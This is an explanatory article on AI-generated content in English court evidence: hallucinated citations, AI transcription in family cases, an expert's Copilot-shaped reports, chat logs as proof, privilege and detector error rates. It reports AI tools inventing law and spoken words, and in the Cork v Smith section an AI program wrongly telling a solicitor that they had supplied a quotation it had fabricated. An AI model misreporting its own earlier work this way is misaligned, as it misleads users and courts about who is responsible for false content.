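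Referral only works if the person has a regulator. In a 2026 professional discipline case, PSA v NMC and Tchampet, a representative cited three cases, none of which supported his argument. He had been a solicitor until a tribunal struck him off in 2011, and had worked as an unregulated representative since. Kingsley Napley reports that he immediately admitted using AI. The court warned him about contempt and took no further steps.

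In the worst cases, a court can ask the police to consider investigating a lawyer for perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A barrister once went to prison for 12 months for causing someone else to put a fake authority before a court, in a case that did not involve AI.

### Why a careless error may not be contempt

The contempt warning in a statement of truth reflects Rule 32.14 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which covers making a false statement without an honest belief in its truth and causing someone else to make one. The maximum sentence for contempt is two years in prison.

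The difficulty is deciding whether the witness honestly believed the statement. The bystander whose chatbot added that the van jumped a red light is mistaken, but not in contempt, if she reads the sentence and sincerely thinks she remembers it. If she knows she never saw the lights and leaves the sentence in to help her friend's claim, she has no honest belief in it, and it is no defence that a chatbot wrote it.

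The bystander who signs without reading is harder to classify. Sharp confirms that negligence about whether something is false is not enough for contempt. But a statement of truth declares that the signer believes the contents, and a person who has never read them can hardly claim that. A court might find her in contempt if she signed without caring whether any of it was true, but would be much less likely to if she had skimmed a draft that she thought a chatbot had only tidied up.

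Rodney suggests that judges will be cautious about contempt proceedings even against professionals. Judge Grimshaw described the solicitor's conduct as a "reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy", but thought there was unlikely to be enough evidence that the solicitor had deliberately misled the court. He added that contempt proceedings would be disproportionate anyway, because the cases seemed to exist, the solicitors had apologised, and the errors had made little difference to the appeal.

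Contempt must also be proved to the criminal standard, which means the judge has to be sure. In Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet (2025), litigants in person relied on a summary of a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision and said the summary had come from their "extensive legal network". Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to start contempt proceedings. The litigants might have known that the summary was fake, but he doubted that any judge could be sure they did, and nobody could force them to say who had supplied it.

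Lying about using AI may be more dangerous than using it. The barrister in Ayinde denied, in a witness statement verified by a statement of truth, that she had used generative AI to prepare her list of cases or her written grounds. The judges could see only two explanations for the fictitious authorities, either of which would be contempt: she had included them deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was extremely junior and partly because there were also questions about her supervisors' conduct, but warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

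The same risk applies to an ordinary witness. A woman whose chatbot exaggerates the speed of a van in her statement can say she missed the change, and a judge may well believe her. She will find it much harder to claim an honest mistake if she then signs a second statement denying that she used a chatbot.

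## AI transcripts and reports in family court evidence

False content can get into family court evidence through a social worker's notes, even when nobody asks a chatbot for a witness statement. A local authority that thinks a child is in danger at home can ask a family judge for a care order, which gives it parental responsibility and lets it decide where the child lives. Much of the evidence comes from social workers, who describe what they saw and heard on visits over many months. Some now record those visits and use AI software to write them up.

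The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, found that 85 local authorities were using AI transcription in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) published a lecture on family justice in which the speaker acknowledged that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use AI transcription tools.

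### From a home visit to the witness box

Suppose a social worker visits a mother of two and, with her agreement, records the conversation on a phone. A baby is crying and the grandmother keeps joining in. The mother says, "Some nights I think they'd be better off without me shouting at them," and then goes quiet for a while.

The software first turns the sound into text. The baby drowns out the mother's last three words, so the transcript reads, "Some nights I think they'd be better off without me." The software can also add words at this stage. Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, explains that language models help these tools fill gaps when the audio is poor or contains long silences (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*). This makes the text more plausible but fabrication more likely. For example, the software might transcribe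 the mother's silence as "I can't cope."

Transcription software also has to work out who is speaking. If a grandmother says she used to smack her children and it never did them any harm, but the transcript attributes the remark to the mother, it will look like a parent's admission even though every word is accurate.

A language model then condenses forty minutes of talk into a page, leaving out most of the conversation and rewording the rest. "Better off without me" becomes "Mother expressed suicidal ideation", and a story about bath time that showed her fondness for the children disappears. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence* lists altering people's voices in case records among the risks that social workers and employers identified. This is a particular problem with children, because the judge has to consider their wishes and feelings and may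 know these only through a social worker's notes.

The social worker should check the draft before saving it. She will probably remember the shouting and correct the note if she reads it that evening, but she may not if she gets to it on Friday, after nine other visits. Once the note is on file, a psychologist and the next social worker may repeat it in their own reports, and a judge could then mistake one transcription error for a concern that three professionals had reached independently.

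In September the council applies for a care order. The social worker, or a colleague who has taken over the case, writes a court statement from the file and signs it. The mother's barrister asks what her client's exact words were, and the social worker can only read out the note. The mother denies ever talking about suicide, but she can't remember what she did say, and the software deleted the audio in April. The judge must decide which version is more likely, and may well prefer a professional's note from the time over the denial of a parent who wants to keep her children. Nobody has tried to mislead the court, unlike the officer in Gibson, who told Copilot exactly what he wanted.

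If the council had kept the transcript, the barrister could at least show that the word "suicidal" came from the summary, but would need the recording to show that three words were missing.

### When the recording no longer exists

Lefley wrote in September 2026 that some transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. A leaflet for families about Magic Notes, which social workers use, promises a "reliable record of every element of our conversation" and says the social worker will have access for about eight weeks. The normal legal limit for care cases is 26 weeks, and the disputed conversation may have happened long before the case began. Either period will usually have run out by the final hearing.

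She calls the loss of the audio potentially "a fatal flaw" because without it a court can't fairly resolve a dispute about what a parent said. The loss also helps dishonest parents, since someone who admitted to hitting a child can blame the software, knowing that no recording can contradict them. Lefley calls this the liar's dividend.

The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes the JUSTICE work as research, but Hilborne reports it as a blog post, and the post's evidence of real mistakes comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law, the Institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. The researchers heard about several errors, including an AI summary that wrongly recorded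 that a person had expressed suicidal ideation.

Interviews like these can show that such errors happen, but not how often. They probably miss the worst ones, because a social worker can describe only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The suicidal ideation appeared in a summary, so the software may have transcribed the person's words correctly and then summarised them wrongly, in which case a better microphone would not have helped.

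A fair objection to Lefley's argument is that deleting the audio leaves a judge in much the same position as before, because family courts have relied on social workers' handwritten notes for decades, usually with no recording. But a social worker who writes her own note can explain in court how she came to choose a word, and may admit that she was unsure, whereas she can't explain why a language model generated it. A note from a recorded conversation also looks more authoritative than handwriting, although nobody can check it any better once the audio has been deleted.

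The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the recording, which could make AI notes easier to check than handwritten ones. According to Lefley, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe in criminal cases. JUSTICE wants judges, practitioners, social workers, regulators and people affected by care processes to agree standards for family cases, including how to preserve audio without holding too much private data or running out of storage. Lefley thinks it is unrealistic to wait for vendors to change their tools.

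Keeping every recording for years would be intrusive, and most visits never lead to a court case. A simpler first step would be to send parents the note within a week or so, while the recording still exists, and to keep the audio if they object or the council is considering court action. Parents already have some reason to want this, as Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* reports that some record social workers because they never received the notes of a meeting or disagreed with them.

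### Accuracy and time saved

Testers usually measure a transcript's accuracy by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If the imaginary home visit contained 6,000 words and the software's only mistake was to drop "shouting at them", the word error rate would be 3 divided by 6,000, or 0.05 per cent. That rate would be very low even though the transcript wrongly suggests that a mother is suicidal. The basic measure also ignores who said each word, so attributing the grandmother's remark to the mother would not count as an error.

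In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition system as it stood in 2023. About 1 per cent of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38 per cent of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they introduced violence. Whisper was more likely to invent words for people who paused for longer, which is worrying for social work, where someone may fall silent because the subject is painful.

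Those figures are now old. Parker's *Transcribing trust* (2025) describes newer speech recognition as far more accurate than earlier systems, so 1 per cent may well be too high for a good current tool. But speech in a noisy kitchen is harder to transcribe than a clear recording, and the figure doesn't include errors that a language model adds when it summarises the transcript.

Sargeant's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in UK civil, family and administrative justice and mapped 45 tools. Only a small minority had a publicly available evaluation, and those evaluations relied on users' own estimates of time saved and on whether users liked the results. None of the evaluations of UK deployments she found examined whether human oversight works in practice, although official guidance treats oversight as the main safeguard. The Ada Lovelace Institute called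 current approaches to evaluation in social work "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

The time saved is still a serious argument for these tools. The Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* came out of an effort to cut social workers' unnecessary workload, and many social workers told the Institute that they were already benefiting. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, thinks the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care. Social workers may also notice more if they can look at a child instead of a notepad.

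But listening to a forty-minute recording again to verify one page would use up most of the time the software had saved, so few people will do it routinely. Reading the draft the same day is quicker and will catch glaring errors, though probably not a missing "never" in a sentence that still makes sense. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace report as finding that social workers take full responsibility for the output but differ widely in how reliable they think it is. Those who trust the software more will presumably check less.

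Milne and colleagues' study of police statements showed that handwritten notes do not set a high standard for accuracy, and a tired social worker's notes may be no better. AI notes could easily contain fewer errors and still be more dangerous in court, if the remaining errors are fluent inventions that nobody remembers making. To find out, someone would need to repeat Milne's comparison on real home visits, using the recording, the AI draft and the final saved note.

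### Copilot in the Cornwall assessments

An expert's use of AI caused a different problem in Cornwall County Council v M, which Judge Flexman heard at Truro Family Court in September 2026. According to the Transparency Project, a charity that explains family court cases to the public, the parents had subjected two of three children, and an older sibling, to extensive physical abuse over a considerable period. The mother had returned to her country of origin. The father, who was likely to be deported, wanted relatives there to bring up the children, while the council planned to keep them in care in England.

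An independent social worker, acting as an expert witness, assessed the parents and the relatives. Courts usually give such an expert's conclusions considerably more weight than those of the council's own social workers, so they accept the extra cost and delay.

She submitted five assessments, including updates. The first didn't mention AI. In the second, she answered questions about her use of AI, saying that she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. Later reports contained comments that Copilot appeared to have addressed to her. One described a version as half the length and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Another comment was that the wording "keeps the tone balanced and analytical".

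These comments suggest that Copilot did more than correct her spelling. Either a person or a program had to decide what to leave out of a version half as long, and choosing which facts matter is a large part of an expert's job when assessing whether relatives can look after abused children. The comments also make it doubtful that she had reviewed the reports properly. They don't prove that she wanted a report designed to survive cross-examination, because chatbots often praise their own drafts without being asked.

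So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that the judge found AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report and that he could not give it considerable weight. He still had reports from the council, a psychologist and the children's guardian, and mentioned no difficulties with those. In a case with only one assessment of the relatives, a judge who discounted it might have to order another, which would make the children wait.

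Judge Flexman accepted some of her uses of Copilot, seeing "no significant issue" in using it to transcribe conversations and help with spelling and grammar. The court rules already require experts to account for any third party's involvement in their report, and he thought this could cover AI as well as people. An expert can therefore use Copilot for routine work but should disclose it, and must do the professional analysis herself. He also discussed the Academy of Experts' January guidance, which lists learning about complex concepts as one possible use of AI. According to Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*, 89 per cent of respondents to a 2025 survey thought expert witnesses needed specific guidance on AI.

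Lefley's warning makes his relaxed view of transcription harder to accept. He pointed out that Copilot was a closed, secure tool with no risk of publication, which is a good answer to concerns about confidentiality. But a secure tool can still omit a word or attribute it to the wrong person, and an expert who relies on an inaccurate transcript may reach a wrong conclusion even without using AI for the analysis.

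In November Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a senior High Court judge, advised experts to tell their instructing solicitors about any planned use of AI, even if nobody asks. According to So, she saw the main danger as "the erosion of independent judgment". This describes the Cornwall problem better than hallucination does, since neither So nor the Transparency Project reports that Copilot invented any facts about the family.

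### Other family cases from 2026

Few of the other family judgments that mention AI concern a professional's evidence. The full title of the Family Court's *Re A, B, C, D* (2026), a Bournemouth case about a mother, a father and their children, includes the words "Use of AI: hallucinations". These refer to a skeleton argument, a written outline of a party's legal case, and not to false evidence about the family. The court criticised the skeleton argument because its writer had not checked her citations. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Erasure request in Children Act proceedings* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that she still did not really accept how serious this was.

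Re B arose from an eight-month-old's fractured skull, and the parents had learning difficulties. Judge Hesford herself used a secure AI tool built on Copilot to turn her findings into short, plain summaries, which all the advocates found immensely useful, according to *AI in the family courts*, a commentary by the family lawyer julia507. The social workers' software also summarises, but here the original was kept, so anyone who doubted a bullet point could check it against the judgment.

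M v F is closer to the problem of the social worker's notes, although nothing in julia507's account suggests that the witness was a professional. The witness had used AI to help prepare a statement for a fact-finding hearing, at which a family judge decides whether disputed events happened. Lawyers questioned the witness at length about the AI's role in the statement, but the judge was still not entirely clear about the process afterwards. julia507 drew the account from Matthew Lee's commentary and treated it with some caution because the full judgment was not yet available.

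## How AI use by a witness is discovered and proved

Anyone who suspects that a chatbot wrote a witness statement needs to find out both whether AI produced the words and whether the facts are true. If a cyclist tells a chatbot how a van hit her and signs the statement it returns, the statement may be entirely accurate even though AI wrote every sentence. A witness who writes a statement by hand may also lie throughout. Proof that AI wrote the words gives a judge good reason to examine the statement more closely, because the chatbot may have added something, but somebody still has to find any addition.

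### Chat logs as proof: Cork v Smith

The best evidence of AI use is usually the witness's conversation with the AI tool. In Gibson, the saved prompts showed what the officer asked Copilot for. A complete log can also show where each sentence came from and who changed it.

The fullest English example is Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, an insolvency judgment from May that concerned invented legislation, not testimony. An insolvency practitioner was moving to a new firm, and solicitors at Pinsent Masons asked the court to transfer his cases to someone else. Judge Mark Mullen asked what power he had to release the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. In a letter dated 30 March, the solicitors quoted a rule that gave the judge that power. He looked up rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules on the government's legislation website and found that it deals with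 who may apply for a transfer. The quoted words appeared nowhere in the rules.

When the court asked for an explanation, the firm replied that the words were a "summary conclusion" and not meant as a quotation. The judge could not accept this, because the letter had set the words out in italics after the phrase "provides as follows". He ordered the writer of the letters and the responsible partner to explain themselves in witness statements and say whether AI had generated the text. The firm also produced 59 pages of conversations between its AI program and a junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A.

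The logs showed that the rule had come from an AI program. On 20 March Lawyer A typed "tell me exactly what 12.37(5) says", and the program returned the invented text with advice to check it against the official version. Lawyer A emailed the text to a supervisor without mentioning AI. At 2.27pm on 30 March, Lawyer A asked again and got the same words and another warning. The program's last message, at 2.42pm, recommended quoting the real rule. Lawyer A sent the letter for filing at 2.51pm, apparently after removing the quotation marks but leaving the italics.

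A court needs the whole log, as one exchange shows. When Lawyer A asked the program where the quotation had come from, it replied that Lawyer A had supplied it. In fact, the program had fabricated the quotation ten days earlier, and Lawyer A had only asked for it to go into the letter. Anyone who saw only a screenshot of that reply would have blamed Lawyer A for the program's fabrication. The same could happen to a witness who hands over a few selected pages, or to a lawyer who asks a chatbot to explain its own earlier work.

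The logs were not enough to establish whether Lawyer A had been honest. After the court's query, Lawyer A pasted the real rule into the program, which replied that the quoted words did not exist and that the firm should admit it. Lawyer A instead asked it to "build in why we referenced this provision". Mullen thought this might be read as an attempt to create a cover story. But Lawyer A had also typed that they didn't want to mislead, and may have been trying to find out the program's reasoning without realising that there was none.

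The logs also could not show what Lawyer A did outside the program, such as whether they opened the real rule. The judge had no statement from Lawyer A and heard no cross-examination, so he made no final findings. He thought contempt proceedings would be disproportionate and left the question of honesty to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, to which the firm had already reported itself.

A witness's chat log would have similar limits. If a bystander types "the van was doing about 40" and the chatbot writes "at a dangerous speed", the log proves that the chatbot chose the stronger phrase, but not how fast the van was going, because the bystander may have been mistaken or lying to the chatbot. The log is much more useful if a fact appears first in the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot mentioned a red light before the bystander did, the judge has a specific reason to doubt that detail.

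### When a party must disclose the logs

Pinsent Masons handed over its logs, so Mullen did not have to decide whether he could force the firm to. Most civil cases include disclosure, the stage at which each side reveals relevant documents, including ones that damage its own case. The Civil Procedure Rules define a document as "anything in which information of any description is recorded". Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) concludes that this definition can include prompts, answers, chat history and system logs.

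A party has to disclose a chat only if it is relevant to the dispute and within the party's control. A claimant who told ChatGPT one version of a meeting and signed a witness statement giving another would probably have to disclose the conversation. If the witness is a bystander with no stake in the case, the conversation belongs to them, and the other side would normally need a separate court order to get it. Small claims have simpler rules and usually don't require this kind of disclosure.

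The duty to preserve documents starts as soon as litigation is contemplated, and solicitors must tell their clients about it. It covers electronic documents that the party would otherwise delete routinely. Chat logs can be hard to preserve because they may sit on an AI company's servers and be deleted automatically after a short period. Parties in employment tribunals have no express duty of this kind, but the law firm Lewis Silkin thinks the tribunals' disclosure orders imply one.

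In August 2026 the firm knew of no case about preserving AI records, but courts have penalised people who destroyed other kinds of evidence. A judge can order forensic recovery of deleted data, or draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing document would have harmed the person who destroyed it. In Kaur v Sun Mark (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a decision to strike out a claim for a remedy after the claimant destroyed evidence on a phone and in a notebook. A litigant who deletes an embarrassing ChatGPT conversation during a case could face the same argument.

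Asking for the other side's prompts can also backfire. Lewis Silkin's *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025) points out that an employer who demands a claimant's chats may have to answer questions about its own use of AI in letters, investigation reports and consultation scripts.

### Whether privilege protects a chat

Legal privilege lets people withhold some confidential communications from the other side, even relevant ones. Legal advice privilege protects exchanges between a client and a lawyer. Litigation privilege can also protect communications with other people, if the dominant purpose is to conduct litigation that has started or that the parties reasonably expect.

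English courts have not yet decided how far either kind of privilege covers a conversation with a chatbot. The most direct comment is in the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), decided by three immigration judges in November 2025 and reported in 2026. They wrote that uploading confidential documents to "an open-source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain and waives privilege. They treated Microsoft Copilot as a closed tool without this risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution*, no English court or tribunal had commented directly on the point before.

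The comment has limited force because the judges were considering whether to refer legal representatives to their regulators, and had not been asked to order disclosure of a chat. Their account of the technology is also doubtful. ChatGPT is not open-source in the usual sense, and a document typed into it does not appear on a public web page. The company that runs the service may keep the text or use it for training, so the user does lose control over it, but this is different from publishing it.

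The Chancellor of the High Court, a senior civil judge, was more careful in a speech that April, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He had asked ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder for breaking his window, and noticed that the exchange resembled a new client's first conversation with a lawyer. Privilege would have covered all of that conversation with a real lawyer, but in 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege even to tax accountants. The Chancellor added that conversations with public AI systems would not seem to qualify anyway, because they do not appear to be confidential. He accepted that there might be more to say about what happens to the information.

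Litigation privilege is probably the better argument for someone without a lawyer, because it does not depend on having one. American courts have disagreed about similar protections. In February 2026, a New York court required a criminal defendant to disclose his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, while a Michigan court let a litigant without a lawyer withhold AI prompts and answers. Mondaq's *New York court finds client chats with generative AI tool Claude* cautions that the analysis may differ under English law.

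English law does not protect communications made to further a fraud, so nobody should count on privilege to hide a plan to invent evidence. The position is less clear for an honest witness. Someone who tells their story to a free chatbot should assume that the other side may read it. A solicitor who uses a secure system to advise a client is much safer, and the Chancellor found it hard to see how this could affect the client's privilege. Linklaters' *A waiver of privilege* notes that privilege cannot be restored once waived.

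### Phone searches and earlier recordings

A phone search can uncover AI use that a witness has not mentioned, as it did in FGD. It can prove that the witness had a set of suggested answers, and perhaps when they saved them. It may not reveal the prompts, and it can't prove that the witness memorised the answers or that any of them are false. A search that finds nothing proves little, because the witness may have used a laptop or the conversation may exist only in an online account.

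An earlier recording gives better evidence about the facts because it shows whether the witness's account has changed, though not why. If a red light appears only in the later statement, that detail may have come from a chatbot, a solicitor, a friend or the witness herself. The first account may also be the wrong one.

In Gibson, by contrast, the interview transcript confirmed details in a statement that Copilot had written. This check is impossible without a recording or transcript.

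### False citations and impossible details

A citation to a case that does not exist is often the first sign of AI use, because a judge can check it in minutes. One of the immigration advisers before the Upper Tribunal had relied on a case called Horleston, but the reference number he gave belonged to an equal pay case. He first told the tribunal "unequivocally" that he had not used a language model to draft the document. After checking his browsing history, he could not explain the citation and accepted that AI might have created it. He guessed that he had clicked on Google's AI search by accident.

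The judges asked Google's AI about Horleston themselves, in slightly different ways, and got several different sets of judges who had supposedly decided it. This made the adviser's guess plausible, but it could not establish what he had clicked on months earlier. A false citation is therefore good evidence that someone failed to check, but weaker evidence of exactly how the mistake happened.

Proving that citations are false can still be hard work when there are many of them. Penningtons Manches Cooper describe an employment case in which a claimant cited 46 cases. Nine were fictitious, and he had misrepresented the other 37. Somebody had to search the databases and prepare a table of the errors for the tribunal. The tribunal ordered the claimant to pay several thousand pounds in costs.

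False law can reasonably make a judge suspicious of the evidence that comes with it. In Cork v Smith, the invented rule made Judge Mullen wonder whether he could trust the other documents from Pinsent Masons, so he told the firm's client to come to court and confirm his witness statement. The statement turned out to have nothing to do with the hallucination. The firm gave evidence that AI had played no part in the application documents, and the judge called the client blameless and later released him from having to attend.

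An impossible detail about events shows directly that part of the account is wrong. If a statement describes a van jumping a red light at a junction with no traffic lights, that sentence is false whoever wrote it. The error does not prove that a chatbot was involved, since people misremember junctions. Most invented details are too plausible to be caught this way.

### Cross-examination

A barrister can ask whether the witness used AI. Both the clinic owner in Humphrey and the claimant in Hegarty admitted that they had. Prince reports in *AI and the evolving risks to justice* that judicial guidance from October 2025 tells judges that if a chatbot seems to have prepared a litigant's documents, they should ask what checks the litigant made.

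If the witness denies using AI, the barrister can ask about the wording of the statement. A man whose statement says that the van "negotiated the corner" may struggle to explain the word "negotiated". He might then say, "It just came round the corner," which is more useful to the judge than the original sentence. According to Lewis Silkin, cross-examination is often the best way to find out whether a witness stands by both the wording and the facts.

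But a witness may stumble over a word because a solicitor chose it, or because he is nervous. His confusion about "negotiated" would also be a poor reason to disbelieve him about the van. The barrister needs to ask about the event itself, including where the witness was standing and what he could see. If he can answer in detail, he may be reliable despite his borrowed vocabulary. There is more reason to doubt his evidence if he can only repeat the statement.

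Questioning sometimes fails to resolve the matter, as in the family case M v F, but physical evidence can help. In the 2026 case UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta, a man was coached through smart glasses, which the court noticed partly because they caused electronic interference during the hearing. He denied that the glasses had influenced his evidence, and the judge did not believe him. Prince does not report that AI supplied the answers, so the case is better evidence of live coaching than of chatbot use.

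### Style and AI-text detectors

Readers who use chatbots a lot can become good at recognising their prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by AI. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong about only one article. This result may not carry over to witness statements, which police officers and solicitors were writing in a stiff style long before ChatGPT.

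The strongest stylistic evidence is text that makes sense only as a chatbot's message to its user, like the comments left in the Cornwall expert's reports. General polish is much weaker evidence. Even when a judge can recognise AI phrasing, its importance depends on "what exactly it has been used for, and what it has produced", as the tribunal said in Warrener-Iglesias (quoted by Tughans).

Software detectors are meant to do the same job automatically. A detector scores a passage using patterns that distinguish known human writing from known AI writing. It can miss an AI-written text (a false negative) or wrongly flag a human one (a false positive).

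Detectors vary widely in quality. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on texts of different kinds and lengths. The commercial detectors did better, and one of them, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on text that other software had altered to look human. Some detectors are therefore useful, but a court would need to know which detector produced the result and how it performs on documents like the one in dispute.

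Human writing that AI has edited is harder to classify. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested detectors on human writing that a language model had polished to different degrees. The detectors often flagged text with only minimal polishing and had trouble telling light editing from heavy editing. The judge in Godwin needed to make that distinction, because the witnesses admitted only to light help from ChatGPT. A positive result would have been consistent with both their account and a complete rewrite.

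Writers whose first language is not English are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged as using AI, because some detectors look for predictable wording and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English proficiency test and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged 61 per cent. Those detectors are now old, and the best current ones may be much fairer. Even so, anyone using a detector against a Greek-speaking claimant should have evidence of how often it wrongly flags people who write English as she does. The 2025 studies are also dated, since people now use newer models than the ones they tested.

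Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false accusations if most statements are genuine. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a court receives 1,000 witness statements, of which AI wrote 100. A detector catches 80 per cent of the AI-written statements and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others:

| | AI-written | Genuine | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
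| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 125 statements, and 45 of those flags (36 per cent) are wrong. A flagged witness in this example is therefore 64 per cent likely to have used AI, although a judge who heard that the detector had "a 5 per cent error rate" might easily think the figure was 95 per cent. If the witnesses were all writing in a second language and the detector wrongly flagged 20 per cent of their genuine statements, it would flag 180 genuine statements and 80 AI-written ones, so more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

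The result also depends on how common AI-written statements are. If AI wrote half of the 1,000, the original detector would correctly flag 400 of them and wrongly flag 25 genuine ones, so only about 6 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Half may be closer to the truth for people without lawyers. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then one of the most senior civil judges in England and Wales, said in February 2026 that almost every litigant in person was now using AI, according to Prince. But the more common AI help becomes, the less a court can learn from a flag about any particular witness.

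These percentages don't measure whether witnesses told the truth. In the first example, all 80 people whose AI-written statements the detector caught might have described the events accurately, and some of the 855 it correctly left alone might have lied. To find out, the court would have to compare what they said with the camera footage, the emails and other witnesses' accounts, as it would without the detector.

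## What chatbots do to a witness's memory

A chat log may show that a chatbot mentioned a red light before the witness did. But if the witness sincerely remembers the light, she can give false evidence without lying, and a barrister won't expose the mistake by attacking her honesty. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake for half a century, and a few have recently tested whether chatbots cause it.

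### The misinformation effect

People who receive misleading information after an event often report it later as their own memory. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. In one of the first studies, published in 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The average answer was 32 mph when the question said that the cars "contacted" each other and 41 mph when it said "smashed", according to *Visual memory*. In a second experiment, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely than those who had heard "hit" to say a week later that they had seen broken glass. There was none, according to *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025).

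A chatbot that rewrites "he came round quick" as "at considerable speed" makes a similar change, but the witness then reads the stronger phrase as part of her own account.

The effect tends to be stronger when the false information arrives long after the event, because the memory has faded and the witness is less likely to notice a conflict. Repetition also strengthens it. In an experiment with a film of a burglary and a car chase, people accepted false details more often after encountering them three times than once. People can remember a detail but forget where they got it, so a witness may later recall a sentence from a draft as something she saw.

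Some of the effect may come from people reporting what they think the researcher expects, rather than from a change in memory. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1978 experiment online, using a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Misled participants reported the correct traffic sign less often than the others. When the researchers let people bet points on their answers and gave them more options, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Some witnesses who repeat a chatbot's detail may therefore still know that they never saw it, and careful questioning could bring that out.

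Researchers disagree more about whether anyone can plant a memory of an entire event. In a famous study, people came to "remember" getting lost in a shopping mall as children. When researchers repeated it, trained coders classed 35 per cent of the accounts as full or partial memories, but only 14 per cent of the participants said they remembered getting lost (*Current state of 'lost in the mall'*). This dispute matters less for chatbots, which are more likely to alter a detail of a real event. But the gap between the two figures matters to courts, because an observer can mistake a person's belief that something happened for a memory of it.

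### Retelling and confidence

Going over an event can help or harm a witness's memory. An early attempt to recall it can stabilise a fragile memory, but a witness who makes mistakes in the retelling practises those too. Practising some details may also make a person forget related ones, although the evidence on this is mixed. Describing a culprit's face can make it harder to pick him out of a line-up.

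Approving somebody else's version of events may be particularly risky. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports an experiment in which researchers altered people's answers about an event they had witnessed and presented the altered answers as the participants' own. Some participants accepted these answers and explained why they had given them, which could change what they later reported remembering. A witness who reads a chatbot's draft, signs it and then defends it to her solicitor is doing something quite similar.

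A witness who has told a story many times usually tells it more fluently and may feel surer of it, but neither fluency nor confidence makes the story more likely to be true.

### Gestmin and Practice Direction 57AC

English commercial judges worried about this well before chatbots. Robert Sharp's *Evidence based on recollection* reproduces the best-known statement, by Mr Justice Leggatt in the 2013 High Court case Gestmin v Credit Suisse. He wrote that people rewrite their memories whenever they retrieve them, and that it is a mistake to treat a vivid or confident recollection as more likely to be accurate.

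He thought litigation made the problem worse. A witness usually wants to help the side that called her. A lawyer who knows which facts matter drafts her statement, often years after the events, and it may go through several versions. Months later she rereads it before giving evidence. This process fixes the statement's contents in her mind, "whether they be true or false". For commercial cases, he proposed that judges place little if any reliance on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and base their findings on documents and known or probable facts.

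Not every judge accepts this. In a 2019 case against an NHS trust, Judge Gore warned that Gestmin was not a statement of legal principle, that Leggatt had heard no expert evidence about memory, and that Gestmin was a commercial case, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *CXB v North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust [2019] EWHC 2053 (QB)* (2019). The third point is important for the 2026 cases because a court deciding whether a van jumped a red light may have no documents to consult, such as the emails a bank keeps.

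Documents can also depend on memory. In Jaffe v Greybull Capital, two "patently honest and truthful" witnesses disagreed about what somebody had said at a meeting about eight years earlier, and one of them had written a note within a day of the meeting. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* reports that the judge considered what the science of memory might mean for the reliability of even documents written at the time. A witness's conversation with a chatbot on the evening of an accident would deserve the same caution.

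In 2019, a working group of judges and practitioners concluded that the usual way of preparing witness statements "may corrupt memory", according to the NSW Bar Association's *The ethics and practice of witness preparations*. The group's recommendations led to Practice Direction 57AC. The text published by the Ministry of Justice describes memory as "a fluid and malleable state of perception", which various influences can alter without the person noticing.

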